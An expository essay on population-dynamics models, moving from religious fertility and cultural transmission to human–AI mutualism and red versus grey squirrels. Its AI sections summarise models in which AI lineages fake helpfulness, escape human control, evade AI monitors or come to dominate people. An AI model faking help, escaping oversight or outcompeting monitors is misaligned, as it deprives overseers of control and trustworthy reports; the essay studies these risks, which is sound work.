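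A young group's political weight also lags behind its share of the population. The Yeshiva World's *ELECTION DEMOGRAPHICS* (2026) reports official figures in which Haredim make up 13.9% of Israel's population but 10.5% of eligible voters.

### Will the religious inherit the earth?

Kaufmann extended the argument to most of the world's religions. British Religion in Numbers' *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* summarises his 2010 book as arguing that fundamentalists are on course to take over by having more children than secular people and religious moderates. *Secularism, fundamentalism, or Catholicism?* (Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon, 2010) projected that the nonreligious share of Americans would peak before 2043.

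American religion has so far moved the other way. Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* projects that Christians could fall below half of the population within a few decades if people keep leaving Christianity at recent rates. Church Times' *Researchers plot slide of religion in the US* (2022) reports that the Christian share, then 64%, falls to between 35% and 54% by 2070 across Pew's scenarios. In a later reply, *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*, Kaufmann accepted that the United States would continue to secularise for decades but expected the trend to level off by mid-century.

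That could still happen, but a modest birth advantage is easy to lose. If religious women have 25% more children than secular women, a net loss of 20% of those children cancels the advantage. Devout families in France have probably had more children than secular ones since the eighteenth century, and France is now one of the more secular countries in Europe. Kaufmann's argument is strongest for the Amish and Haredim, who have very large families and unusually high retention.

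### Growth by conversion

Early Christianity grew about as fast as the Amish, but mostly by conversion. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300, a tenth of the Roman Empire's population. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, this requires growth of 40% a decade, or a doubling every 21 years. If Christians had only enough children to replace themselves, a congregation of 100 could have grown at this rate without mass conversions by gaining three or four converts a year.

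At the same rate, Christians become a majority in an empire of 60 million by 350, as Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* reports. By 370 they would number 63 million, more than the empire's population. The logistic law for shares is more realistic because converts become harder to find as fewer pagans remain. Under that law, the Christian share rises from 10% in 300 to 50% in about 366.

Stark's calculation shows that steady growth could have been enough, but it can't establish that growth was steady, because both of his population figures are rough guesses and any two figures fit some constant rate. The historian Bart Ehrman values the calculation but reports that specialists faulted Stark for using ancient sources uncritically. Stark supported the 40% figure by comparing it with the Mormon church, which Ehrman says grew that quickly for most of its history until recently. The church's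 membership rose only 18% between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million.

### Must inherited fertility raise world population again?

Some researchers expect natural selection to reverse falling birth rates even without groups like the Amish. Large families contribute more than their share of the next generation, so if the tendency to have many children is partly inherited, average fertility should rise.

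Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added the heritability of fertility to the United Nations' population model. They assumed a heritability of 0.3, meaning that genes account for 30% of the differences in fertility between people. Following Fisher's fundamental theorem, they calculated the rise in fertility per generation by dividing its variance by its mean, then multiplied the result by the heritability. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation once a country has completed its transition to low birth rates, whether women there have one child on average or three. With this change, the projection for 2100 is 2.21 children per woman worldwide instead of 1.82, and 12.4 billion people instead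 of 11.3 billion.

The equation measures only the effect of selection, and culture can lower fertility much faster than selection raises it. South Korean fertility fell from about 6 children per woman in 1960 to 0.84 in 2020. This drop of about 2.6 children per 30-year generation is almost nine times the rise that Collins and Page expect from selection. Demographic and Health Surveys show fertility falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in India it has fallen even among the groups with the most children.

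A population can also shrink even when children resemble their parents. Suppose women in the most fertile group have 2.5 children each, 75% of the children stay, and nobody joins. Each generation is then 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 times the size of the last, so the group shrinks even though its birth rate is above replacement. A group grows in the long run only if the children who keep their parents' habits outnumber the parents. The Amish and Haredim currently meet that condition easily, but most groups with slightly larger families may not.

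In *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Collins and Page assume world fertility will soon stop falling, near replacement level. One of the two replied in a comment on the site that they had argued only that heritability works against the decline, and that whether fertility would climb back above replacement was a fair question that needed more research. On that reading, inheritance is a reason to raise population forecasts somewhat, but it does not guarantee growth.

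Selection for larger families failed in one historical case. For centuries, people in north-western Europe married late and many never married, which kept births down. Couples who married young had more children, so if those children had also married young, the custom should have disappeared. Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2022), in *How did the European Marriage Pattern persist?*, studied families in England and Quebec between 1650 and 1850 and found that children followed the custom of their community rather than inheriting their parents' individual choices about marriage.

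### Parents, peers and institutions

Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out the mathematics of such cases in a 1981 book on cultural transmission. In their terms, culture can pass vertically from parents to children, horizontally between people of the same generation, or obliquely from other adults, such as teachers and priests. Only vertical transmission directly turns a higher birth rate into a larger share of the population for the parents' culture.

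With transmission from both parents and peers, a culture's share p changes as

dp/dt = (s + c)p(1 − p)

where s is its advantage from births and deaths, and c is the net rate at which contact with the other culture wins people over. If s is 2% a year and c is −3%, the more fertile culture loses ground and falls from half of the total to a quarter in about 110 years.

Institutions can work faster because one teacher reaches many children. If schools lead 90% of each generation to give up their parents' language, only 1% of children still speak it after two generations. Yet the language's last fluent speakers may have as many descendants as anyone else. Rome's pagans likewise had Christian descendants, and hunter-gatherers who took up farming changed their way of life without dying out. Genetic absorption, one proposed fate of the Neanderthals, changes a population's ancestry instead.

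Schools matter to forecasts of Haredi growth. Regev and Miletzky report that the share of Haredi primary pupils in state-run Haredi schools rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. They attribute this mainly to economic pressure rather than a change in belief, so the shift won't necessarily lead more children to leave the Haredi community.

### Using AI as a substitute for skill

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models competition between two ways of using AI. "Complement" users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let AI produce most of it. People switch by imitating others who do better, so one practice can displace the other without anyone dying or having fewer children.

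In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short by a typical error a, but results vary by a spread b, and a few people surpass their model. AI reduces both the error and the spread, and substitution reduces them more. In a group of N people, the results compared with the previous best are:

average learner: −a + 0.58b

best learner: −a + b(0.58 + ln N)

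The table uses reductions from one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations, with a group of 1,000 and invented starting values of 5 for the error and 1 for the spread.

| Use of AI | Error | Spread | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a substitute spreads because it gives the average person the best result. But the next generation learns from the best person, and top performance improves much more slowly when everyone's work is alike. In the simulation, groups that used AI as a complement started behind but overtook those that used it as a substitute after 18 generations of learning.

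Group selection can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, whose members mostly imitated one another but sometimes copied outsiders. Groups of complement users eventually became more skilled, and other groups then copied their way of using AI. Across 100 runs, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of encounters were within a group. With more mixing between groups, substitution spread everywhere before complement users had time to build up their advantage. The 90% condition is hard to meet in professions whose members can see each other's work online.

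Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong quantitative support. Experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but nobody has measured the effect over generations of learners. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same AI system and that its effects never change. Most importantly, AI in the model only helps people copy the best human, so all progress must come from variation among people. Zhong and colleagues note that new AI systems might supply the missing variety. Skill could then keep rising under substitution, though less and less of it would come from people.

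## What changes when two populations depend on each other?

People who let AI do most of their work come to rely on it, and AI relies on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The competition equations leave this out, because in them each population can only hold the other back. Reversing the sign of the competition terms turns that harm into a benefit:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ − b₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ − b₂₁N₁)/K₂)

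Each member of population 2 now adds b₁₂ places for population 1 instead of filling some, and each member of population 1 adds b₂₁ places for population 2. Biologists call this mutualism because both populations gain, as bees and flowers do. If only one sign changes, one population gains at the other's expense, as a parasite does.

### Growth without limit

Gause and Witt published equations of this kind in 1935, and Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, count them as the first model of mutualism. Their obvious flaw is that they allow populations to grow without limit. If each population would number 1,000 alone and both coefficients are 0.5, each settles at 2,000. At 0.9, each settles at 10,000. At 1 or above, both keep growing, because every new member of one population makes room for at least one new member of the other, which makes room for more of the first.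 With coefficients of 1.5 and growth rates of 1 per year, two populations of 1,000 would become infinite in about 13 months.

Real benefits level off. A flower needs only so many visits, and a bee can make only so many in a day. One way to include this is

dN₁/dt = kN₁(K₁ + BN₂/(h + N₂) − N₁)

with a matching equation for population 2. K₁ is the number of places without the partner, B is the most places the partner can add, h is the partner's number when it adds half of them, and k sets the speed. If K₁ is 1,000, B is 3,000 and h is 1,000 for both populations, each settles at about 3,300. The first few partners still add three places each, which would have caused runaway growth in the original equations.

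Hale and Valdovinos reviewed about 90 years of two-species models and found that those with saturating benefits generally predict that both populations can persist at high numbers, whatever causes the saturation. Stone (2020), in *The stability of mutualism*, found that mutualism can increase population sizes and make communities more resilient, although ecologists have often thought of it as destabilising.

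### Partners that cannot live alone

Obligate dependence means that a population cannot maintain itself without its partner. In the equation above, K₁ is then zero or negative. Suppose it is −500 for both populations, so that each partner has to make up a shortfall of 500 places before the other can have any. With B and h as before, the results are:

| Number in each population | Places for each | What happens |
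|---|---|---|
| 400 | 357 | Both shrink |
| 500 | 500 | Both hold steady, but any disturbance tips them up or down |
| 700 | 735 | Both grow |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Both hold steady |
| 1,200 | 1,136 | Both shrink |

If both start above 500, they settle at 1,000, and if both start below 500, they die out. A surplus of one partner does not necessarily make up for a shortage of the other. With 10,000 members of one population and 10 of the other, both die out, because the large population collapses before the small one has grown enough to support it.

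The populations can also collapse suddenly. If B falls from 3,000 to 2,900, no starting numbers are high enough for the populations to survive, and two populations of about 700 each fall to zero. In the earlier competition example, by contrast, the level at which the weaker population settled fell smoothly to zero as its rival's effect increased.

(The original equations have a threshold too. Obligate partners that help each other strongly grow without limit above it and die out below it, while those that help only weakly always die out. A figure caption in the 2021 review had these two cases the wrong way round, which *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) put right.)

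Today only AI is obligate. If people have 1,000 places of their own in this example and AI has −500, AI can recover from any shock as long as the human population is intact. If people came to need AI as much as it needs them, say to run farms and power grids, a large enough shock to either population could wipe out both.

### How a partner stops being needed

In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) studied how a mutualism between two yeast strains changed as one nutrient became easier to get elsewhere. One strain could not make the amino acid leucine but leaked tryptophan, and the other could not make tryptophan but leaked leucine. The researchers diluted the mixture tenfold each day, so a strain had to double 3.3 times a day to survive.

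Adding amino acids changed how much the two yeast strains needed each other, but nothing else about them. With neither amino acid in the liquid, both strains died out. With a little of each, they survived together but not apart. As the researchers added more, each strain could live alone but still did better with the other. With more still, the leucine-dependent strain benefited from living with the other strain but harmed it, which is parasitism. At higher levels both did worse together than alone, and at the highest level the faster-growing strain displaced the other.

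This is probably the best experimental analogy for AI that gradually stops needing people, although the yeasts, unlike people, could not bargain, pass laws or refuse to cooperate.

### When a parasite gains by sparing its host

A population that lives off another can also benefit from limiting the harm it does. Suppose a parasite kills its hosts at a rate of v per day, and hosts otherwise die or recover at a rate of 0.1 per day, so an infection lasts 1/(0.1 + v) days on average. Suppose also that the parasite infects √v new hosts a day, so extra harm brings diminishing returns.

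| Rate of killing per day | New hosts per day | Length of infection | New hosts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 8 days | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 days | 1.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2 days | 1.26 |

A very deadly parasite would spread more if it were milder. But if hosts would otherwise last only two and a half days, the best rate of killing for the parasite would rise to 0.4, because it gains little by sparing a host that will soon be gone. Mildness also stops being an advantage when several strains share a host, because a mild strain then keeps the host alive for strains that exploit it faster.

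An AI lineage that helps people has the same difficulty. Richer and healthier people can build chips and make repairs for every lineage, including those that didn't help. The lineage that helps therefore uses its own resources, but its competitors benefit as much as it does.

### Why selection could favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao look for a benefit that only the helpful lineage receives, and find one in repair after shared failures. In each AI generation there is a probability p of a shock that hits every instance of a lineage at once. A fraction f of the instances help people, which uses up a fraction c of their resources. The rest put everything into making more copies. If people restore only the helpful instances and the lineage cannot repair itself, its long-run growth rate is

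p ln(fH) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf))

H is the number of successors that a restored instance leaves, and m is the number that an unhelpful instance leaves in a normal generation. Raising the helpful share f increases the first term and reduces the second, and the total is highest when f = p/c. With a shock probability p of 0.02 and a cost c of 0.10, selection favours a helpful share of 0.20.

| Helpful share | Restored after a shock | Resources given up in a normal generation | Growth rate lost, on average |
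|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.065 |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.052 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.064 |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.103 |

Helping works like an insurance premium. A lineage that pays nothing grows fastest in normal times and vanishes in the first shock.

The favoured share falls if people make mistakes or if AI can repair itself. Let q be the probability that people restore a helpful instance, with 1 − q the probability that they restore an unhelpful one, and let a be AI's own repair capacity as a fraction of the human one. The formula becomes

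f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + a)/(2q − 1)

With perfect targeting, the favoured share reaches zero when a is about 0.204, so helping people is no longer favoured once AI has only about a fifth of their repair capacity. Even if AI cannot repair itself at all, the share reaches zero when q falls to about 0.86.

AI can reach that point without new technology. If people can make only a fixed number of repairs, less human help is available per instance as the number of instances grows. If AI's own repair capacity per instance starts at 2% of the human capacity per instance, it would pass 20.4% once the number of instances had grown a little more than tenfold.

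The result also assumes that instances choose independently, so that some help while others do not. If all the instances in a lineage act together, the lineage must be wholly helpful or wholly unhelpful. Lo and Zhao's formula for that case implies that self-repair at just 0.6% of the human level is enough to end all helpfulness in this example. Companies usually train their models to behave consistently, so this case may be more realistic.

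Rewards could matter more than disaster repair. If people also reward helpful instances in normal times, and the reward at least replaces the resources that helping uses, selection favours lineages that always help. In the example, a reward of 10% of an instance's resources would be enough if it went to every helpful instance and no others. Such rewards are close to the contracts that Cowen wanted in a model, and they are a more familiar mechanism than repair.

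Someone also has to find out which systems help. That takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, so in the model people who skip the effort leave more descendants, and careful targeting can die out. This part is less convincing because a government can fund testing from taxes within a few years, long before any inherited habit has spread.

Punishing unhelpful AI also has limits. Suppose an instance loses 10% of its successors by helping, 15% by faking help convincingly, and 20% by escaping human control, and that evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Lo and Zhao calculate that genuine help wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. Selfishness still wins if the penalty is weaker, and faking wins if it is stronger, because the penalty also falls on honest systems that evaluators misjudge.

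### Enough help for people to survive

To work out how much help people need, Lo and Zhao give the human growth rate as

g + E(fG − (1 − f)D)

where g is the growth rate without AI, G is the good that helpful activity does, D is the harm that unhelpful activity does, and E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as instances come to outnumber them. If E can rise without limit and AI can outgrow people without their repairs, people survive only if f exceeds D/(G + D). When help and harm are equally strong, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful.

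In the example with perfect targeting, self-repair at 5% of the human level gives a favoured share of 0.15. People would then survive only if helpful activity did at least 5.6 times as much good as unhelpful activity did harm. The formula assumes that AI affects births and deaths in this simple way, and nobody has measured G or D.

If AI depends wholly on human repair, people can restore fewer instances as their own numbers decline, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. AI then does less harm, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that such AI cannot drive human numbers to zero, as long as its influence on human growth has an upper limit.

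That guarantee is weaker for real populations, because the equations treat numbers as continuous and so let a population fall to a millionth of its size and come back. People need mates, food and doctors, and might not recover from a decline that a population in the model would survive. On the other hand, chip factories and power grids probably need many workers, so AI that depends on people might collapse while people were still numerous.

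When AI can partly repair itself, chance can determine the outcome. In one set of simulations, p is 0.10, c is 0.20, people target correctly 98% of the time, and the required helpful share is 0.32. Selection favours that much help only once AI's own repair capacity is below about 17% of people's. There are too few people at the start to meet this condition, but both the human and AI populations are growing.

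In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back, and by the fourth generation people were numerous enough to sustain their growth. Another run had the same starting point but only one early shock, and AI multiplied faster. People began to decline before the favoured share reached 0.32, and their decline reduced that share further. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

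The 52% applies only to those settings. In a separate test without rewards or self-repair, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of the other values and found that selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. These fractions depend on the ranges chosen for the values, so Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities.

Even where selection favours the right amount of help, producing it may take a long time. A lineage with the best share in the table above gains on a fully helpful one by about 0.051 per generation. By the logistic law for shares, it would take about 180 generations, or 45 to 180 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. Developers' decisions will probably change AI behaviour much sooner.

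### Governance as part of the equations

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, adds institutions as a separate variable. The simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. (The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence.) The initial level of AI development affected the outcome most. Removing governance from the baseline case led to AI domination, but too much governance also led to a bad outcome because it stifled useful AI development.

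These outcomes largely follow from the model's assumptions that governance reduces conflict and that strong penalties suppress AI growth. Under Chakraborty's main theorem, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium if the stabilising forces outweigh the mutual benefits. The theorem cannot apply to the simulated world, which has three possible outcomes. The model is useful for showing that the same rules could work if they begin while AI is still weak and fail if it is already strong, but it cannot show how strong AI would have to be for them to fail.

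### Exchange and leverage

Whether people benefit from a relationship with AI also depends on what they can demand. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a bargain over one unit of resources, in which people get a share x and AI keeps the rest. If people withdraw their cooperation, AI can still produce a fraction θ of what it could produce with their help.

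AI that cares nothing for people will agree to an exchange only if its share, 1 − x, is greater than what it could make alone, θ, so it will give up at most 1 − θ. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. Exchange can then keep people at that level only while θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.9, AI would offer at most a tenth of the resources, and people's welfare in Mohseni's formula would be 62% of its level before AI.

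This condition depends only on how much AI relies on people, not on how capable it is, because greater capability raises what AI can produce with people and without them in the same proportion. Even if AI does rely on people, they may not get a good deal, since bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without an agreement. If AI could outbid them for land and energy, that might be less than they had before AI existed.

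Threats are a second source of leverage. People could keep their fifth of the resources against fully independent AI if a breakdown would reduce AI's output by more than a fifth. But a fixed threat loses force as AI's output grows, because a trillion dollars of damage is half of a $2 trillion output and only 1% of a $100 trillion output.

Some people also have more leverage than others. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, those groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. But someone who controls a vital input that nobody else can supply could do very well while everyone else does badly.

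Once people have no leverage, they depend on AI caring about them. In the example, if independent AI can turn all the resources into 10 units of whatever it wants, then by Mohseni's formula it must give human welfare at least 76% of the weight in its decisions. At 1,000 units, the minimum is 99.7%. These percentages depend on the units chosen, and the 99.7% figure assumes that AI always finds more uses for extra resources. If its wants were limited, much less care would be enough.

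Caring systems also have to survive competition with selfish systems, which keep all their resources. If a caring system leaves people a fifth of its resources, and monitors take half the resources of each selfish system they catch, the monitors must catch more than 40% of selfish systems for caring ones to have the advantage. If the monitors are themselves AI systems and would catch 80% when all of them are reliable, the catch rate falls to 40% when half of the systems are selfish, and selfish systems take over once their share exceeds half.

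Mohseni assumes but does not show that AI will become independent as it becomes more capable. If that is true and AI wants every resource, we should expect exchange to fail. The useful result is that capability and dependence should be measured separately, because a highly capable AI system could still need people to mine copper and repair power lines.

### Law, or being left alone

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. According to Mohseni, they argue that these rights would make repeated, mutually profitable trade possible, so each side would have something to lose by attacking. They set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal therefore applies while AI systems still gain from trade.

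Mohseni objects that law only moves the problem to its enforcers, who must either care about people or be built to obey. This overlooks that AI systems competing with one another might want their own property to be secure, and that seizing people's property could weaken the rule that protects theirs. How much this protects people depends on whether the AI systems could agree to exclude people from the rule without undermining it among themselves.

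Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have, because people then lose nothing if bargaining fails. Their disagreement is about how much AI and people would compete for land and energy.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without any bargain or conflict. As Mohseni summarises their argument, governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on people's work and thinking. Automation ends that reliance, which removes one reason to take account of what people want.

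Lo and Zhao model a related process, in which people give up the ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability lowers a person's reproductive success and helps only when AI fails. If it lowers reproductive success by 30% and AI has a 9% chance of failing per human generation, selection favours keeping the ability in about 30% of cases. If the chance of failure falls to 0.9%, the figure is 3%. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to do without it or to restrain it. Schools and armies can avoid this outcome by preserving skills that individuals have little reason to keep, but someone has to fund that work even in years when nothing goes wrong.

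### Merging into one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI might stop being two populations. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their idea, in which AI becomes "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began when one microbe started living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and cannot live outside it.

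According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), such a merger requires the combination itself to have offspring that resemble it, so close cooperation is not enough. An AI service that everyone used would change how people evolve, but the combination of people and AI would not reproduce. It could reproduce if AI lineages that copy themselves became tied to particular people, or if children inherited their parents' AI. Rainey also considers firms, which could have descendants if their routines were stored in AI that could be copied to a new site and recruit staff there. Competition could then favour firms whose employees did as the AI directed.

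People would survive a merger but would not stay in charge. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position even though they created AI. That position may not be permanent either. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

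The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out conditions but does not predict that people and AI will meet them. One reason to doubt that they will is that AI generations are much shorter than human ones. A child who inherited a parent's AI would receive a model decades out of date. If the family kept replacing it with the latest version, the child would inherit little more than access to a service.

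## Which assumptions make simple models predict replacement too readily?

Species introductions provide many real-world tests of the competition models, and most introduced species have not eliminated the natives they compete with. In New Zealand, 2,069 introduced plant species now grow wild, more than the number of native species. Yet the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines pointed to only three documented extinctions of native plants, or about one for every 690 introduced species, according to The New York Times (2008).

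*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are much more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species to extinction. It lists introduced species among the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. The most vulnerable native species live on islands, have had little exposure to mammals that hunt or graze, and have nowhere to escape to.

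The simplest models, in which a small advantage leads to complete replacement, seem to predict extinction too often. They assume that the advantage is constant, that everyone mixes, that only two populations matter, that the loser never adapts and that nobody intervenes. They also leave out niche differences, which can let a weaker competitor persist.

### Extinctions that have not happened yet

New Zealand's low count may partly reflect how slowly species disappear. A native species with 100,000 plants that shrinks by 2% a year would take about 570 years to fall to one plant. After 200 years, about 1,760 plants would remain, so the species would still count as a survivor.

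*Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* adds that good data are scarce and that people control many invasive plants, which may have saved some native species. The Robinson Crusoe Islands off Chile may be a counterexample. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* argues that extinctions have limited the number of plant species there. But people also brought grazing animals to such islands, so competition between plants may not have caused the extinctions.

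The argument that extinctions are delayed is reasonable, but it could account for any number of missing extinctions. It needs evidence that the natives are still declining, or that they fail to recover when they become rare. Without such evidence, three extinctions are consistent with both lasting coexistence and very slow replacement.

### An advantage that depends on the trees

North American grey squirrels have replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales since people first released them in 1876. Britain now has about 2.7 million greys, according to *Grey Squirrel Density and Damage in Relation to the Presence of Predators* (Ham, Scopes and colleagues, 2026). ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) puts the number of reds at 287,000.

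The greys' advantage varies from place to place. The table applies the invasion test to figures, in squirrels per square kilometre, from *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion* (Howell, White and colleagues, 2024).

| Woodland | Reds alone | Places greys would fill | Greys alone | Places reds would fill | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly broadleaf | 60 | 128 | 80 | 37 | Greys |
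| Conifer | 23 | 16 | 10 | 14 | Reds |

Assuming a constant advantage can also make replacement look too likely if the advantage fades, or too slow if it grows. Under the logistic law for shares, a newcomer goes from 1% to 99% when its advantage, added up over the years, reaches 9.19. A constant advantage of 0.5 per year reaches that total in 18 years. If the advantage starts at 0.5 but fades by about 10% a year, the sum never exceeds 5, and the newcomer levels off at 60% of the total population. If it grows by about 10% a year instead, replacement takes ten years.

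Greys do badly among conifers, so the layout of the woods matters too. Howell and colleagues simulated a landscape of alternating blocks of conifer and mixed woodland. Greys replaced reds everywhere when the blocks were 2 km across, presumably because they kept arriving from the neighbouring mixed woodland, but reds survived in the conifers when the blocks were 5 km across. A refuge therefore has to be large and suit the weaker competitor better than the stronger one, because distance alone only delays the stronger competitor.

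### A virus on one side

Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills reds within about two weeks. In a 2003 model that Howell and colleagues update, greys replace reds in about 15 years through competition alone and in about seven with the virus. Only the faster time matches field observations.

Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, found a much bigger effect. Red squirrels lost ground 17 to 25 times as fast in Norfok and Cumbria, where greys carried the virus, as in parts of Scotland and Italy where they did not. This compares the area lost per year across a region, whereas the previous result compares the time to replacement in a single place. The four regions also differ in ways other than the virus, so the larger effect probably isn't due to disease alone.

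Red squirrel populations can survive squirrelpox. In 2008 an outbreak at Formby, on the Merseyside coast, killed 90% of the reds, but their numbers later returned to the earlier level because conservationists were keeping greys out. Where greys are present, they occupy the vacated habitat before the reds can recover.

The virus spreads mostly between red squirrels, and Howell and colleagues estimate that it needs at least 32 reds per square kilometre to persist. Conifer woods hold only about 23, so outbreaks there die down. In the simulations, reds in a conifer block 10 km across survived even with the virus. In 5 km blocks, the virus confined them to the corners of the landscape, where they had fewer grey neighbours.

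Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, give a case in which the virus changes the outcome as well as the speed. They set the greys' carrying capacity at 1 and the reds' at 0.8. The two species coexist at 0.78 and 0.54 without the virus, but the reds die out when it is present. If the greys' death rate then rises from 0.4 to more than about 0.63 per year, the reds can persist despite the virus. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast for any real wood.

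### The return of the pine marten

The pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, is that extra source of deaths. People had killed so many martens that the species had almost vanished from Britain and Ireland by the time grey squirrels spread. It began to recover after gaining legal protection in the 1970s and 1980s.

*Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys of Ireland from 2007 to 2019. The marten's range grew by 205% and the red squirrel's by 52%, while the grey's shrank by 41%. Greys disappeared from 85% of the 10-km squares they shared with martens in 2007.

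For *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* (2018), Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues put out 223 feeders in Scotland that collected hair from visiting animals. Grey squirrels were less likely to live where martens were more active, while red squirrels were more likely to live there. Culling is a poor explanation because it had removed only a small fraction of the greys. Neither study was an experiment, but the same pattern appeared in both countries and followed the martens' return. Ham and colleagues also found generally fewer greys in English and Welsh woods that had martens or goshawks, though they surveyed only 22 woods.

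Martens eat both kinds of squirrel, but greys evolved without them. In *Red squirrels exhibit antipredator behavioural changes in response to a native predator*, Reilly and Lawton (2025) filmed reds at feeders and found that they were more watchful and ate less after a marten had visited. But martens do not help reds everywhere. *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* found that martens made reds scarcer in conifer plantations, where reds compete best against greys.

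### Evolutionary rescue

The Lotka–Volterra equations keep the losing population's traits fixed while it declines. A real declining population may already contain or produce a variant that can cope with the new conditions. If that variant spreads before the population dies out, numbers recover, which biologists call evolutionary rescue.

Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 2% a year. One newborn in 100,000 carries a variant that would reverse the decline, and each such newborn has a 10% chance of founding a lasting line.

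| Generation time | Births before extinction | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 490,000 | 39% |
| 25 years | 15,000 | 1.5% |

Both populations shrink equally fast, but the one with shorter generations has about 32 times as many births in which the variant could appear. Shorter generations also let a useful variant spread in fewer years. A large starting population also helps, because it is more likely to contain the variant already. So far, no such variant has rescued red squirrels from squirrelpox, which is still generally fatal to them.

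### People on the reds' side

Red squirrels have also had human help, some of it prompted by a model. *Mathematical modelling drives conservation efforts and policy to prevent squirrelpox spread*, from the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University, describes how the 2003 result led Scottish agencies to trap greys and set up 18 red squirrel strongholds covering about 100,000 hectares. Squirrelpox control cost about £400,000 a year. A later assessment found that this work had slowed the virus but would not keep it out of most of southern Scotland.

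Early action is easier because there are fewer grey squirrels to catch and the red squirrels still slow their growth. In Howell and colleagues' figures for mixed woodland, greys that have just arrived among a full population of reds increase at 0.43 per year, so removing about 35% of them each year would stop their growth. Where the reds have gone, a few greys increase at 0.8 per year, and about 55% would have to be removed. Rushton and colleagues estimated that saving the reds in Cumbria, where greys were already spreading, would take an effective kill of more than 60% each year.

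Nobody has eradicated grey squirrels across Britain, and Ham and colleagues consider it improbable that anyone will. A contraceptive for them is about five years away, according to ShootingUK. In *Conservation management within strongholds in the face of disease*, simulated native populations died out when nobody controlled the invader.

### Errors in the other direction

Simple models can also make the weaker population look safer than it is. They treat its carrying capacity as fixed, although a rival or a third party can destroy its habitat. In the earlier example with carrying capacities of 1000 and 800 and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, population 2 settles at 286. If habitat loss cuts its carrying capacity to 600, it dies out, even though its rival's carrying capacity and competitive effect haven't changed. Forestry may have done something similar to red squirrels. In Roberts and Heesterbeek's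 model, greys exclude reds even without the virus once a wood can support fewer than about 62% as many reds as greys. Replanting a wood with trees whose seeds suit greys better could push it below that threshold.

The equations also let a population survive at any number above zero. If population 2 needed at least 200 members to find mates and maintain itself, it would die out once α₂₁ rose above about 0.67, not 0.8.

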